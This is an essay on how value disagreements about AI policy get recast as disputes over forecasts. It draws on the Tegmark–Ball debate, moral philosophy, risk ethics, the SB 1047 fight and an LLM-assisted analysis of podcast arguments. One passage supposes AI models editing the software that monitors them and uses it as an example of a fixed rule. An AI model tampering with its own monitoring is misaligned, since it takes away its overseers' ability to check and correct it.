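# When value disagreements about AI are recast as disputes over forecasts

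## Disagreements about values and disagreements about forecasts

People who argue about AI policy can disagree about what will happen, as when one person thinks a new system will help terrorists make weapons and another thinks it will not. They can also expect the same outcomes and still disagree, because they care about different things or because one of them thinks some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Evidence bears directly on the first kind of disagreement but may do nothing to resolve the second. Listeners often have trouble telling which kind they are hearing, since people defend moral positions by predicting harm and answer predictions of harm by appealing to rights.

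In late 2025 Max Tegmark and Dean Ball debated whether governments should ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Tegmark, an MIT professor, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks from technology. The institute had just published a statement whose signatories want a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely, and strong public support for building it. Ball, a former White House adviser, had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In the debate transcript, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the host Liron Shapira asked both men for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to catastrophe. Ball said "0.01% or something like that". Tegmark said over 90%, if companies could keep releasing such systems without a regulator like the US Food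 and Drug Administration to stop them. Shapira concluded that their policy views were "totally downstream" of these numbers, and that they would start to propose very similar policies if they met halfway, at 25% or 40%.

This view has some support. Ball told Tegmark that he thought the risks were possible but gave them a lower probability. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a critical reply to one of Ball's essays, traces his confidence to a belief that superintelligence will not be very powerful, and evidence could change that belief.

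Other parts of the exchange fit Shapira's reading badly. The two numbers describe different events, since Tegmark was estimating the chance that people lose control of AI, and Ball the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people. According to the introduction to *Superintelligence*, a rebroadcast of the debate by another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, Ball later wrote that he had made his figure up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. He also gave reasons that do not depend on the figure. He thinks people should be free to release new technology unless they act recklessly or with gross negligence, and he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". Tegmark closed by asking why humanity should give up being captain of its own ship. He wants public consent as well as safety, and a perfect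 proof of safety would not provide that consent.

So Ball might still oppose a ban at 40%, and Tegmark might still want a vote at 1%. Nobody on the programme asked them.

### Terms

A *deontic objection* is an objection that an act is wrong in itself, or violates a right or duty, whatever its results. Tegmark mentioned religious leaders who signed the statement because they see superintelligence as harmful to human dignity, and their objection may be deontic. A *consequence claim* is a claim that an act or policy will have good or bad results. It becomes a *forecast* when someone states it precisely enough to check against events, usually with a probability and a date. Ball came close to a forecast when he guessed that by roughly 2030 a system will have largely solved mathematics and will reason about law better than any person, without the dangers Tegmark fears. His worry that licensing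 AI would make tyranny more likely is a consequence claim, but he gave no probability or date.

The *value premise* of an argument is its claim about what is good, owed or forbidden. Every argument for a policy needs one, even if nobody states it. For example, "AI will eliminate five million jobs" supports a law only with the added premise that losing those jobs is bad enough to justify the law. A claim is a *crux* for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the conclusion.

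*Recasting* is arguing for a position one holds on value grounds as if it rested on a forecast. A woman does this if she finds it degrading for a machine to decide asylum claims but argues in public that the machine will make too many mistakes. *Reverse recasting* is arguing on value grounds for a position that rests on a forecast, as when a man who fears that a model will help someone make a pathogen protests that its release violates the public's right to be consulted. Both may be sincere, since a person can hold the value and also believe the forecast. But if the machine stopped making mistakes and the woman objected as strongly as before, her objection never depended on its mistakes.

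### Belief, attitude and prediction

The American philosopher Charles L. Stevenson drew the underlying distinction, between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude, in *Ethics and Language* (1944) and more briefly in an essay written in 1941 that opens his *Facts and Values* (1963). Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true and neither is content to leave the other's belief alone. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes or favours less, so that both cannot be satisfied, and again neither will let it rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes one of his examples. John's mother does not want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway. Injury statistics will not end their argument unless the figures surprise one of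 them.

Stevenson warned that an argument about attitudes can still be a disagreement in belief. Two people who dispute whether most voters will favour a tax, for example, may feel the same way about the tax. Tegmark cited a poll in which 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. Someone who doubts the poll disagrees with him in belief, while someone who accepts it but denies that the public's wishes should bind developers disagrees in attitude. Ball leaned towards the latter position when he pointed out that the American founders distrusted "raw democratic impulse".

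Most real disputes contain both kinds of disagreement. In Stevenson's main example, a union wants higher wages and a company refuses. They also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen and how much the company earns. Stevenson held that attitude determines which facts count in such an argument and when it stops. The company can truthfully point out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, but the union will call this irrelevant because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude. If the company agrees to pay more, the union drops the subject of living costs even though the two still disagree about them. If they agree on every fact but remain opposed over pay, neither considers the matter settled. So when one side concedes a factual point and the other side's position does not change, a moderator can infer that the position probably did not depend on that point.

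Stevenson thought science could settle disputes about values only as far as shared beliefs lead people to shared attitudes, and whether they do is a matter of psychology. He thought it useful to assume that they will, because people then keep looking for where their beliefs differ. But as a statement of fact, he called the assumption "wholly without any proper foundation of probability". He declined to guess how often people who agreed on all the facts would still disagree.

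Many philosophers reject the theory of ethics behind this, in which a moral judgement is at least partly an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes a rival view, in which two people who disagree about whether eating meat is wrong hold beliefs that cannot both be true. The distinction between values and forecasts holds on this view too. Even if "it is wrong to build a machine that nobody can control" is a belief that is either true or false, it is not a belief about what will happen, so no forecaster can check it.

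In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, the economist Milton Friedman (1966) made the kind of guess that Stevenson had withheld. He judged that disinterested citizens in the Western world, and especially in the United States, disagree about economic policy mainly because they predict different results. Progress in economics could in principle remove those disagreements, whereas differences in basic values were ones "about which men can ultimately only fight". For example, he argued that supporters and opponents of a minimum wage both want everyone to earn a living wage, but disagree about whether a legal minimum will reduce poverty by raising low pay or increase it by putting people out of work.

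Friedman's claim is narrower than people sometimes make it. He called it an empirical judgement, open to refutation, and supported it with examples but no measurements. He granted that two people can agree about every consequence of a law and still disagree about whether to pass it. He also limited the claim to "disinterested" citizens, which excludes Stevenson's union and company, who were also arguing about wages but had a stake in the outcome. Friedman's citizens already share an aim, so they argue only over the means. Tegmark and Ball share many aims, including faster science, but it is much less clear that they agree on who should be allowed to decide what gets built.

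Two other remarks in the essay matter more for AI. Friedman wrote that any policy conclusion "necessarily rests on a prediction" about consequences, which leaves no room for the objection that a policy is wrong whatever its consequences. He also observed that laymen and experts alike are tempted to shape their factual conclusions to fit values they already hold. If that is right, it weakens his own case, because people who really disagree about values will also make different predictions, and an observer who records only the predictions will conclude that they disagree because of those predictions.

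### The threshold rule

A little arithmetic separates the things people may be disagreeing about. Suppose a restriction costs B, and that it prevents a harm of size L which would otherwise happen with probability p. Without the restriction, the expected loss is p × L. The restriction is worth having when that loss exceeds its cost:

p × L > B, which is the same as p > B/L.

The ratio B/L is the *threshold probability*, the probability of harm above which a person thinks the restriction worth its cost.

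American lawyers know the rule from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that drifted off and sank while the employee who should have been watching it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand used the same letters. As Casebriefs, a legal study site, summarizes it, liability depends on whether the burden B of taking care is less than P times L. Doctors use a related rule. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) uses the benefits and risks of tests and treatments to calculate how probable a disease must be before a doctor should test for it, or treat without testing. A test is useful for that decision only if some result could move the probability of disease across a threshold. Likewise, a forecast is useful for deciding a policy dispute only if some result could move the relevant probability across the threshold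 for choosing a different policy.

Suppose a restriction on an AI system has a downside of 2 units and would prevent a harm of 100 units. The restriction is worthwhile if the probability of that harm is above a threshold of 2/100, or 2%. Four people consider the restriction.

| Person | Probability of harm (p) | Size of harm (L) | Threshold (B/L) | View of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 100 | 2% | supports |
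| Ben | 1% | 100 | 2% | opposes |
| Chloe | 1% | 400 | 0.5% | supports |
| David | any | any | none | opposes |

Ana expects to lose 5 units without the restriction and Ben expects to lose 1, while the restriction itself would mean a loss of 2. They give everything the same weight and differ only about p, so agreeing on any value of p would end their disagreement. If better evidence brings both of them to 4%, Ben changes sides, and if it brings both to 1.5%, Ana does.

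Ben and Chloe agree about p and about what the disaster would be like, but Chloe counts it four times as heavily, perhaps because she includes the people who would then never be born. Her expected loss is 4 units, so she supports the restriction. If 1% is the right figure, better forecasting will not resolve their disagreement. New evidence that the risk was 3% would lead them both to support this restriction, but they would disagree again about the next one that was more burdensome.

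David thinks the state has no right to forbid people to build such a system, and he would think so at any p. His objection is *consequence-insensitive*: he says it would stand however large the benefits of the restriction and however small its drawbacks. A forecast also wouldn't change the mind of someone who thinks building the system is wrong in itself and wants the restriction even at p = 0.

A better forecast can therefore settle only the disagreement between Ana and Ben. This is hard to see from outside because the way the four vote doesn't match their reasons. Ben and David vote together, and David may well cite Ben's 1% in public, since a low probability persuades more people than his principle does. Ana and Chloe vote together until somebody shows Ana that the risk is 1%. Chloe, who already accepted that figure, then loses Ana as an ally.

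Even Ana and Ben may not get their answer in time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. As his title implies, he expects the decisive evidence to come too late to use.

The current argument over slowing AI down is in large part about B and L. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" beside those of regulating too little, which makes B/L tiny and the threshold very low. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, accepts a "moderate existential risk" but opposes a pause on the grounds that never developing superintelligence would be worse. The two could agree on p and still disagree about slowing AI down. Dan Hendrycks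 (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, makes the related accusation that utilitarians at AI companies, who imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs, might risk human extinction to get it. If he has described them correctly, showing them a higher p might not stop them.

B also depends on predictions. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that when Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing one would require a surveillance state. B depends on whether he is right, which is a factual question, and on how much it matters to live in such a state, which is a question of value. The simple rule also assumes that the restriction works. If it prevents the harm only half the time, the threshold in the example doubles to 4%, which leaves much less room for error in Ana's estimate of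 5%.

Shapira suggested that Tegmark and Ball would converge at 25% or 40%, but whether they would depends on Ball's objection. Ball named tyranny as his main nightmare and thought licensing could make it substantially more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that he expected licensing to add 30 percentage points to the chance of a tyranny as bad as the catastrophe licensing was meant to prevent. Then B is 30 when L is 100, and his threshold is 30%, so he would oppose licensing at 25% but support it at 40%. If his objection is closer to David's, he would oppose it at both.

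One of his remarks suggests this. He imagined a law under which the Supreme Court would vote only on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world. He expected the court to clear the models every time, so the law would block almost nothing and B would be close to zero. He said he still would not really support it, "for a lot of reasons" that he did not list.

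## How moral objections become predictions, and predictions become moral objections

Ball gave a probability of catastrophe because a host asked him for one, but people with moral objections often bring in predictions unprompted. Some replace the objection with a prediction, some add a prediction to it, and some count the wrong itself as one of the policy's bad results. People who start from a prediction can also arrive at a moral objection, usually by appealing to consent or a fixed rule.

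### Replacing an objection or adding to it

Suppose a hospital plans to have a chatbot tell patients that they have cancer. A nurse objects because she thinks the hospital owes them a human being at that moment. The hospital's review form only has space for risks, so she replaces her objection with a forecast that patients will misunderstand the chatbot more often than they misunderstand doctors. If a trial finds that patients understand the chatbot better, she loses the argument, even though the trial had nothing to do with her original objection.

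She may then make another forecast, perhaps that patients will feel lonelier. But a series of new forecasts is weak evidence of a hidden principle, because a policy can have several faults and a careful critic may raise them one at a time.

An illustrator who objects to companies training image models on her drawings may say both that they took her work without permission and that the models will put illustrators out of work. Economists can check the forecast, so it tends to get most of the attention. If illustrators' incomes hold up, her opponents will say her case has collapsed, even though her complaint about permission is unaffected. Her two reasons also support different remedies. A compensation fund would make up for lost income without giving her any say over her drawings, while a rule requiring permission would give her that say but might do little for her income if enough other artists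 agreed to license their work.

### Counting the wrong as a bad outcome

Suppose an agency is considering an AI system that sells insurance by lying to customers. One official thinks lying to them is wrong regardless of the consequences. To help, a colleague adds "customers deceived: 10,000" to the list of costs, which puts the official's objection in the same table as the money.

Philosophers call the general version of this move *consequentializing*. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. To consequentialize a rival theory is to treat whatever it says makes acts wrong as something that makes outcomes bad. For example, if a theory forbids breaking promises, its consequentialized version counts a broken promise as a bad consequence (James Dreier, quoted in Brown 2011, *Consequentialize This*). Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing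 moral theories*, argues that this procedure works for any plausible theory.

For the procedure to work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains, an act's outcome has to include everything that would be true if someone performed it, including the act itself. Two worlds can then differ in value because somebody lied in one of them, even if everything that happens afterwards is the same. One practical attraction is that decision theory, which works with outcomes and probabilities, can handle moral prohibitions. The entry cites the philosopher Seth Lazar, who consequentializes his own theory for this purpose. A bare prohibition on deception is little help in deciding what to do about a system that has a 5% chance of deceiving people.

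### Killing one to prevent five killings

The method has difficulty with *side constraints*, which are rules against doing something even when doing it would reduce the number of such acts overall. In one of the entry's examples, the mafia will kill five innocent strangers unless you kill a sixth. Many people think you must not kill the sixth.

This prohibition is hard to express as a ranking of outcomes. If each killing has a badness of k, the total is k if you kill the stranger and 5k if you refuse. Killing the stranger therefore ranks higher for every positive k, and making killing count for more only widens the gap. Dreier suggested that absolute prohibitions should have "lexical" priority, meaning that avoiding a violation comes before every other good, as the first letter of a word comes before the rest in a dictionary. That would stop you from killing someone to make a million people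 rich, but it doesn't help here, because both outcomes contain killings and one contains fewer.

The political philosopher Robert Nozick called a theory that aims to minimise rights violations a "utilitarianism of rights". He thought it missed that rights limit what each person may do to others, even when the aim is to reduce violations.

Counting your own killings as especially bad does not repair the ranking, because everyone is supposed to share it. Brown illustrates the problem using two outcomes, one in which only Maria violates a right and another in which only Tom does. A side constraint requires Maria to choose the outcome in which Tom is the violator, and Tom to choose the outcome in which Maria is. No single ranking can put each of these outcomes above the other.

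A ranking that changes with the person who is choosing can do it. Philosophers call such a ranking *agent-relative*.

| Outcome | Killings | Ranking by total killings | Your agent-relative ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| You kill one stranger | 1 | better | worse |
| You refuse and the mafia kills five | 5 | worse | better |

A bystander has no reason to adopt the last column. Defenders of agent-relative rankings say that you have one, because you are responsible for your own conduct in a way that you are not for the mafia's.

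This is why no forecast of total harm can express a side constraint. In the example, everybody already knows for certain that the choice is between one killing and five, and the constraint still forbids the killing. The constraint depends on who does the killing, which a total leaves out.

An AI company might refuse to build a chatbot that secretly manipulates its users, even though it expects five rivals to build one if it stays out of the market. "If we don't, someone worse will" may be an accurate forecast, but it doesn't answer the company's objection. If the company defended its refusal by predicting less manipulation in the world, it would be saying something it believes is false. It could truthfully predict that if it built the chatbot, it would be manipulating people itself, but nobody disputes that, so there is no factual disagreement for evidence to settle.

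Forecasts can still matter to someone who accepts a side constraint. In *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, Emet points out that an absolute ban on killing the innocent would apply even if killing one person were the only way to save all sentient life in the universe, and finds that implausible. Most people's constraints give way at some point, so someone who rejects ordinary cost-benefit reasoning may still want to know whether a disaster would be large enough to override the constraint.

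### What cannot be translated

Brown argues that side constraints are one of several things that consequentialism cannot absorb. His definition is generous to the other side. "The good" can be anything at all, so long as there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds and the right acts are exactly those that lead to the highest-ranked world available. He proves that a moral theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

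- Two people who face the same options have the same right choices.
- Every choice includes at least one option that is not wrong.
- If x is right and y is wrong when both are available, then y is never right when x is available.

The case of Maria and Tom violates the condition that people with the same options have the same right choices. The requirement that at least one option always be permissible rules out theories with absolute prohibitions that can conflict. If violating a right is always wrong and every option violates someone's right, then every option is wrong, whereas a complete ranking of a finite list of options always has at least one at the top.

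The remaining condition rules out the idea that an act can be good enough without being best. Suppose an option is permissible when it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. If the options are worth 80, 100 and 120, the threshold is 96, so 100 is permissible and 80 is not. If the 120 is replaced with a 60, the threshold drops to 80, and both 80 and 100 are permissible. The first case implies that 80 ranks below 100, but the second implies that it does not. A regulator who required AI safeguards to be at least 80% as effective as the best on the market would be using this kind of rule.

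The usual reply about side constraints is that each person can maximise the good relative to that person, much as two runners can both aim to win the same race. Brown answers that there is then no single good. Neither Maria's choices nor Tom's depend on how her outcomes compare with his, so many different rankings of those outcomes fit the theory equally well. He thinks that agent-relative views describe many things to maximise, one for each person, but not that they are incoherent.

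Others dispute parts of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier dismisses as implausible any theory on which every option can be wrong, and another philosopher has proposed a circular ranking, in which A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better than A, so every option is worse than some other. Brown's definition excludes circular rankings. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, denies that constraints have to be agent-relative. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends a form of consequentialism that allows for constraints by judging states of affairs from a first-person perspective. Even if one of these proposals succeeds, a ranking by the number of killings will still favour killing the stranger, so the point about forecasts of total harm still holds.

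A translation can also give the wrong reason for the right verdict. The entry reports an objection by Christopher Howard, who thinks that the reason not to kill the stranger comes from the stranger's value as a person. He says the agent-relative version turns this reason into a self-indulgent wish to keep one's own hands clean. Defenders answer that your reason to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill comes from your duty to respect the stranger. Portmore (2021) goes further in *Consequentializing Constraints*, arguing that a consequentialist framework of this kind explains constraints better than the usual one does. Whoever is right about the theory, the danger Howard describes is real in public argument. An engineer who says "I won't be part of this" can sound as if she is concerned about her own conscience, when she means that her employer would be wronging its users.

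### Imposing a risk without consent

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, fears that the race between AI companies could end in disaster. Fortune (2026) reports him saying that the companies are playing "Russian roulette with every human being on earth" and that governments neglect their duty by letting them. Russell turns his prediction into a charge of wrongdoing instead of stating it as a probability. A company can answer a forecast by arguing that the chance of disaster is small, but that answer is much harder to give to people whose lives it has put at risk.

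The charge rests on the plausible principle that nobody may impose a grave risk on others without their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk compares throwing a brick off a building at someone with throwing one off without checking whether anyone is below. The moral difference between the two is hard to express in probabilities. Counting violated rights and bad intentions as part of the outcome doesn't fully capture it either, because taking a risk is not a property of any possible outcome. Consequentializing therefore has trouble with this principle too.

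Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes disputes over technology as partly a clash between "risk" as a noun and "to risk" as a verb. Supporters of nuclear power talk about how small the risks are, while opponents object to the act of risking a catastrophe. He also gives an example in which adding up harms leads to an uncomfortable conclusion. Gas is leaking in a factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% chance of death each. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. The example is also a problem for a flat ban on imposing risks, since the manager imposes a risk on someone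 either way unless the repairman volunteers.

It is also hard to say what right has been violated if the danger passes and nobody is hurt. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, discusses Stephen Perry's view that a risk is not itself a harm. If a toxin makes a quarter of exposed workers ill, each worker either has the traits that lead to illness or lacks them, and the 25% figure reflects our ignorance of which workers have them. Perry still thinks exposing them can be wrong, because people have an interest in not being harmed and, since that interest matters so much, a second interest in having the first one protected.

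The best-known reply to the consent argument is that it would forbid ordinary activities. Driving through a town or heating a house with coal slightly raises other people's chance of dying, and they never agreed to it. Hansson says that if everyone could veto such risks, we would live in "a society of stalemates". Nozick saw a problem with exempting risks below some probability. Under traditional theories of rights, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. These theories set no minimum size for a harm that is certain to occur, so they offer no principled way to set a minimum probability.

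I find this reply decisive only against the flat version of the principle.

A qualified right against exposure to risk is still possible, and Hansson builds one in steps. He rejects the rule that a risk is acceptable whenever someone else's greater benefit outweighs it, because that lets some people gain by endangering others. Requiring a benefit to the exposed person would stop nearly all traffic, since a stranger's driving does nothing for her. So he allows exchanges, first of the same risk (you may drive near me if I may drive near you) and then of different risks across a whole society. He also requires fairness, because a system could leave one class with all the dangerous jobs and still make its members slightly better off than they would be outside society. His final rule is that a person should be exposed to a risk only if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that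 works to her advantage. Steigleder similarly argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk without sufficient reasons, and also a limited right to do things that endanger others.

Driving passes Hansson's test fairly easily, but advanced AI might not. Most people cannot expose an AI company to any corresponding risk, so they would have to receive benefits in exchange. A farmer who shares the danger but gets little of the wealth could object even if the total gains were enormous. Judging that objection still requires forecasts of how large the danger is and what the farmer will receive, but they now have to show that the arrangement is good for each person, not just in total. Russell's image also contains a forecast, since a revolver usually has six chambers and the charge would be much weaker if this one had a billion.

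Hansson's rule also does not require anyone's actual consent. Someone who adopts it when challenged about driving gives up the claim that each person must agree, and would need a separate argument for a vote.

### Adopting a fixed rule

A prediction can also turn into something that sounds like a principle when people stop trusting their judgement of individual cases. Suppose an AI company forbids its models to edit the software that monitors them, even when an engineer is sure that a particular edit is harmless. Managers adopted the rule because engineers facing deadlines are too often sure of this when they are wrong. A new employee who hears "we never do that" could easily mistake the rule for a deontic objection.

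The rule is compatible with caring only about results. Brown notes that consequentialism is a test of which acts are right and need not be a method for making decisions. Some goals, such as falling asleep, are harder to reach by aiming at them, and a consequentialist may do better by following rules of thumb. The company's rule differs from a side constraint in the reason for keeping it. If engineers' judgements became highly reliable, the managers would have no reason left to forbid harmless edits, but someone who thought such edits wrong in themselves would still object to them.

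Evidence about a fixed rule is therefore evidence about a whole class of decisions. The company could count how often confident engineers were wrong in past cases. Hansson explains that such averages can be trusted when chance evens out over many events. If compulsory seat belts cut expected deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because there are many accidents. Chance cannot even out over a single nuclear war, and a rule meant to prevent one unprecedented catastrophe has no comparable record of past cases.

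People who distrust forecasts can also support opposite rules. Some conclude that nobody should build a powerful system until its developer has shown it is safe, while others conclude that governments should not restrict a technology until someone has shown it is dangerous.

### Burden of proof

Those two rules assign the burden of proof to different people. Choosing between them means deciding whether it would be worse to restrict something harmless or to permit something dangerous. That judgement determines how likely harm must be before a person supports a restriction.

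The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists face this choice in their own work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Heather Douglas later applied the argument to studies of dioxins, in which scientists had to classify ambiguous tumours in rats. Classifying more of them as malignant would miss fewer cancers but produce more false alarms.

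Hansson gives an everyday version. He checks a revolver, finds it empty and says he knows it is unloaded. Then someone points it at his head and asks whether to pull the trigger. He can reasonably say no, although he has learned nothing new about the revolver.

Hansson defends the usual scientific practice of requiring people to prove the effects they claim, because it keeps scientists from chasing every false lead. He thinks policymakers should sometimes act on weaker evidence, with scientists still judging its quality. Part of his reason is that serious harms can be undetectable. If a chemical raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%, it causes about five extra cases, and no study of those people could distinguish that increase from chance. He estimates that for common fatal diseases, even the most sensitive studies may miss an added lifetime risk of one in a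 hundred, so a lack of evidence of harm means little when no study could have detected the harm.

California faced this problem in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. An early version, described in an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, put the burden on the developer, who could make a "positive safety determination" only if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model would make it significantly easier to cause certain disasters, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. The version that reached Governor Gavin Newsom covered models that cost over $100 million to train. It required their developers to test them for the ability to cause critical harm and to put safeguards in place, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office.

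Some opponents objected to the burden itself. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* complained that the bill applied the precautionary principle and would make developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The bill's "reasonably exclude" standard demands less than a guarantee. So does the precautionary principle, at least as international treaties define it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it lets governments act on a scientifically reasonable suspicion of danger before the evidence is conclusive.

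Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in a letter published by the committee's Democrats that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. She said the bill neglected demonstrated harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and pointed out that standardised tests for critical harms did not yet exist. The lack of tests is a fair criticism of a law that relies on them, but it weakens her argument from the lack of evidence, since better tests might have produced some.

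Other objections were about the harm regulation could do. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that limits on open-source models would be a "death knell" for academic AI, as reported by CalChamber (2024), the news service of a business group that opposed the bill. Members of Congress wrote that the bill created needless risks for California's economy "with very little public safety benefit", according to Government Technology. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener told Lofgren that innovation and public safety were complementary goals.

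Supporters thought waiting was the worse mistake. Senator Scott Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to commit the harms in question, and that the issue was whether AI would make it easier for them. His office's press release quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that forty years earlier nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would progress. It also quotes Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, who called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Calvin's reason was a forecast that catastrophic threats may arrive quickly, which he expressed as a complaint about gambling with other people's lives.

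Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wrote that any state regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Wiener replied that it was "patently absurd" to suggest the bill lacked that basis. The two were then arguing about whether the evidence was good enough, but neither said how much would be enough or why. Science alone cannot set that standard, because the standard depends on how bad it would be to regulate too much or too little.

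Two of Newsom's objections did not depend on the standard of proof. He predicted that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, in which case the law would give people a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. Someone who wanted to act early could share both concerns and ask for a different bill.

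Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that setting the standard of evidence too high leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They note that calls for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. That history is a reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it does not show that Newsom or Lofgren was insincere. Some feared technologies also turned out to be safe. Casper and colleagues propose that regulation should first help people find and study the risks. This could appeal to both camps, because it would produce the evidence one side demands without asking the other to wait for a disaster.

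Legislators would still have to choose whether to act early, since some evidence may come too late. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that early measures may turn out to be unnecessary, while waiting may make it impossible to reduce the risk at all. After the veto, Lofgren repeated in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data". When promoting a later bill, SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's office cited a state working group's report on evidence of the dangers. This partly met Lofgren's demand, but left open how much evidence a legislature should need before it acts.

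## Finding the premise on which two sides part

A listener could not tell whether Newsom and Wiener disagreed about the danger of AI or about the downsides of acting too soon. A moderator could have listed the premises of each man's argument and checked which ones the two disputed, or asked each man what future event would change his estimate of the danger. Researchers have tried both methods on disputes about AI.

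### Sorting premises into types

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) divides the premises of an argument into five types. Suppose a teacher thinks her school should not let software grade essays.

| Type | What it asserts | The teacher's premise |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | what a word covers | "Grading an essay means reading it and judging it." |
| Factual | what is or was the case | "Forty schools already use this software." |
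| Forecast | what will happen | "In five years no teacher here will read pupils' essays." |
| Causal | what leads to what | "Pupils write with less care when nobody reads their work." |
| Evaluative | what is good, bad or owed | "A pupil who writes something deserves a reader." |

An evaluative premise means the same as a value premise. Sorting premises this way helps because different types need different responses. A trial could test whether pupils write with less care, and in five years everyone will know whether teachers still read essays. If the head teacher only means something else by "grading", the two can agree on a word. But no trial will show what a pupil deserves, and Koçak and colleagues think such disputes call for reframing or negotiation.

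Separating forecasts from causal premises also helps. The head teacher may agree that teachers will stop reading essays but deny that this will make pupils careless. But Koçak and colleagues count any claim about the future as a forecast, even one without a date or probability, so many of their forecasts are too vague for events to refute.

Two arguments often clash in several places. A clash is a *root* if it does not depend on any other clash, and *derivative* if it would disappear once the speakers settled a root. The teacher and the head may disagree about hiring another English teacher only because they disagree about how good the software will become. If so, settling the question about the software would end their disagreement about hiring.

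### Extracting arguments from a podcast

Koçak and colleagues applied the scheme to episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, and its guests include many AI researchers and technology executives. Language models first summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, then separately listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the two lists with the source and wrote the final version.

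This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with four to seven premises each. The models also added premises that an argument needed but the guest had left out, and 76% of the conclusions relied on at least one of these. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They did not review the next step, in which the models decided where pairs of arguments clashed.

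For that step, the models paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and judged whether one person could hold both. On existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, 82% of the pairs were incompatible, compared with 37% on AI's effect on jobs and 26% on its effect on human relationships. Most optimists and pessimists about AI companions were therefore not contradicting each other. For example, a chatbot can comfort a widower and still be bad for a lonely teenager, and two people who each describe one of these cases may think they disagree.

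### LeCun against Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, told Fridman that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven clashes between the two arguments, three of them roots:

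- Will superintelligence arrive gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards along the way? (forecast)
- Could well-behaved AI systems contain rogue ones, so that people could recover from a failure? (causal)
- Countermeasures have followed earlier technological breakthroughs. Does that history apply to a disaster that allows no second chance? (factual)

The models judged that the other four clashes followed from the question about gradual arrival. One was about analogies. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it over decades, while Yampolskiy prefers the analogy of a perpetual motion machine.

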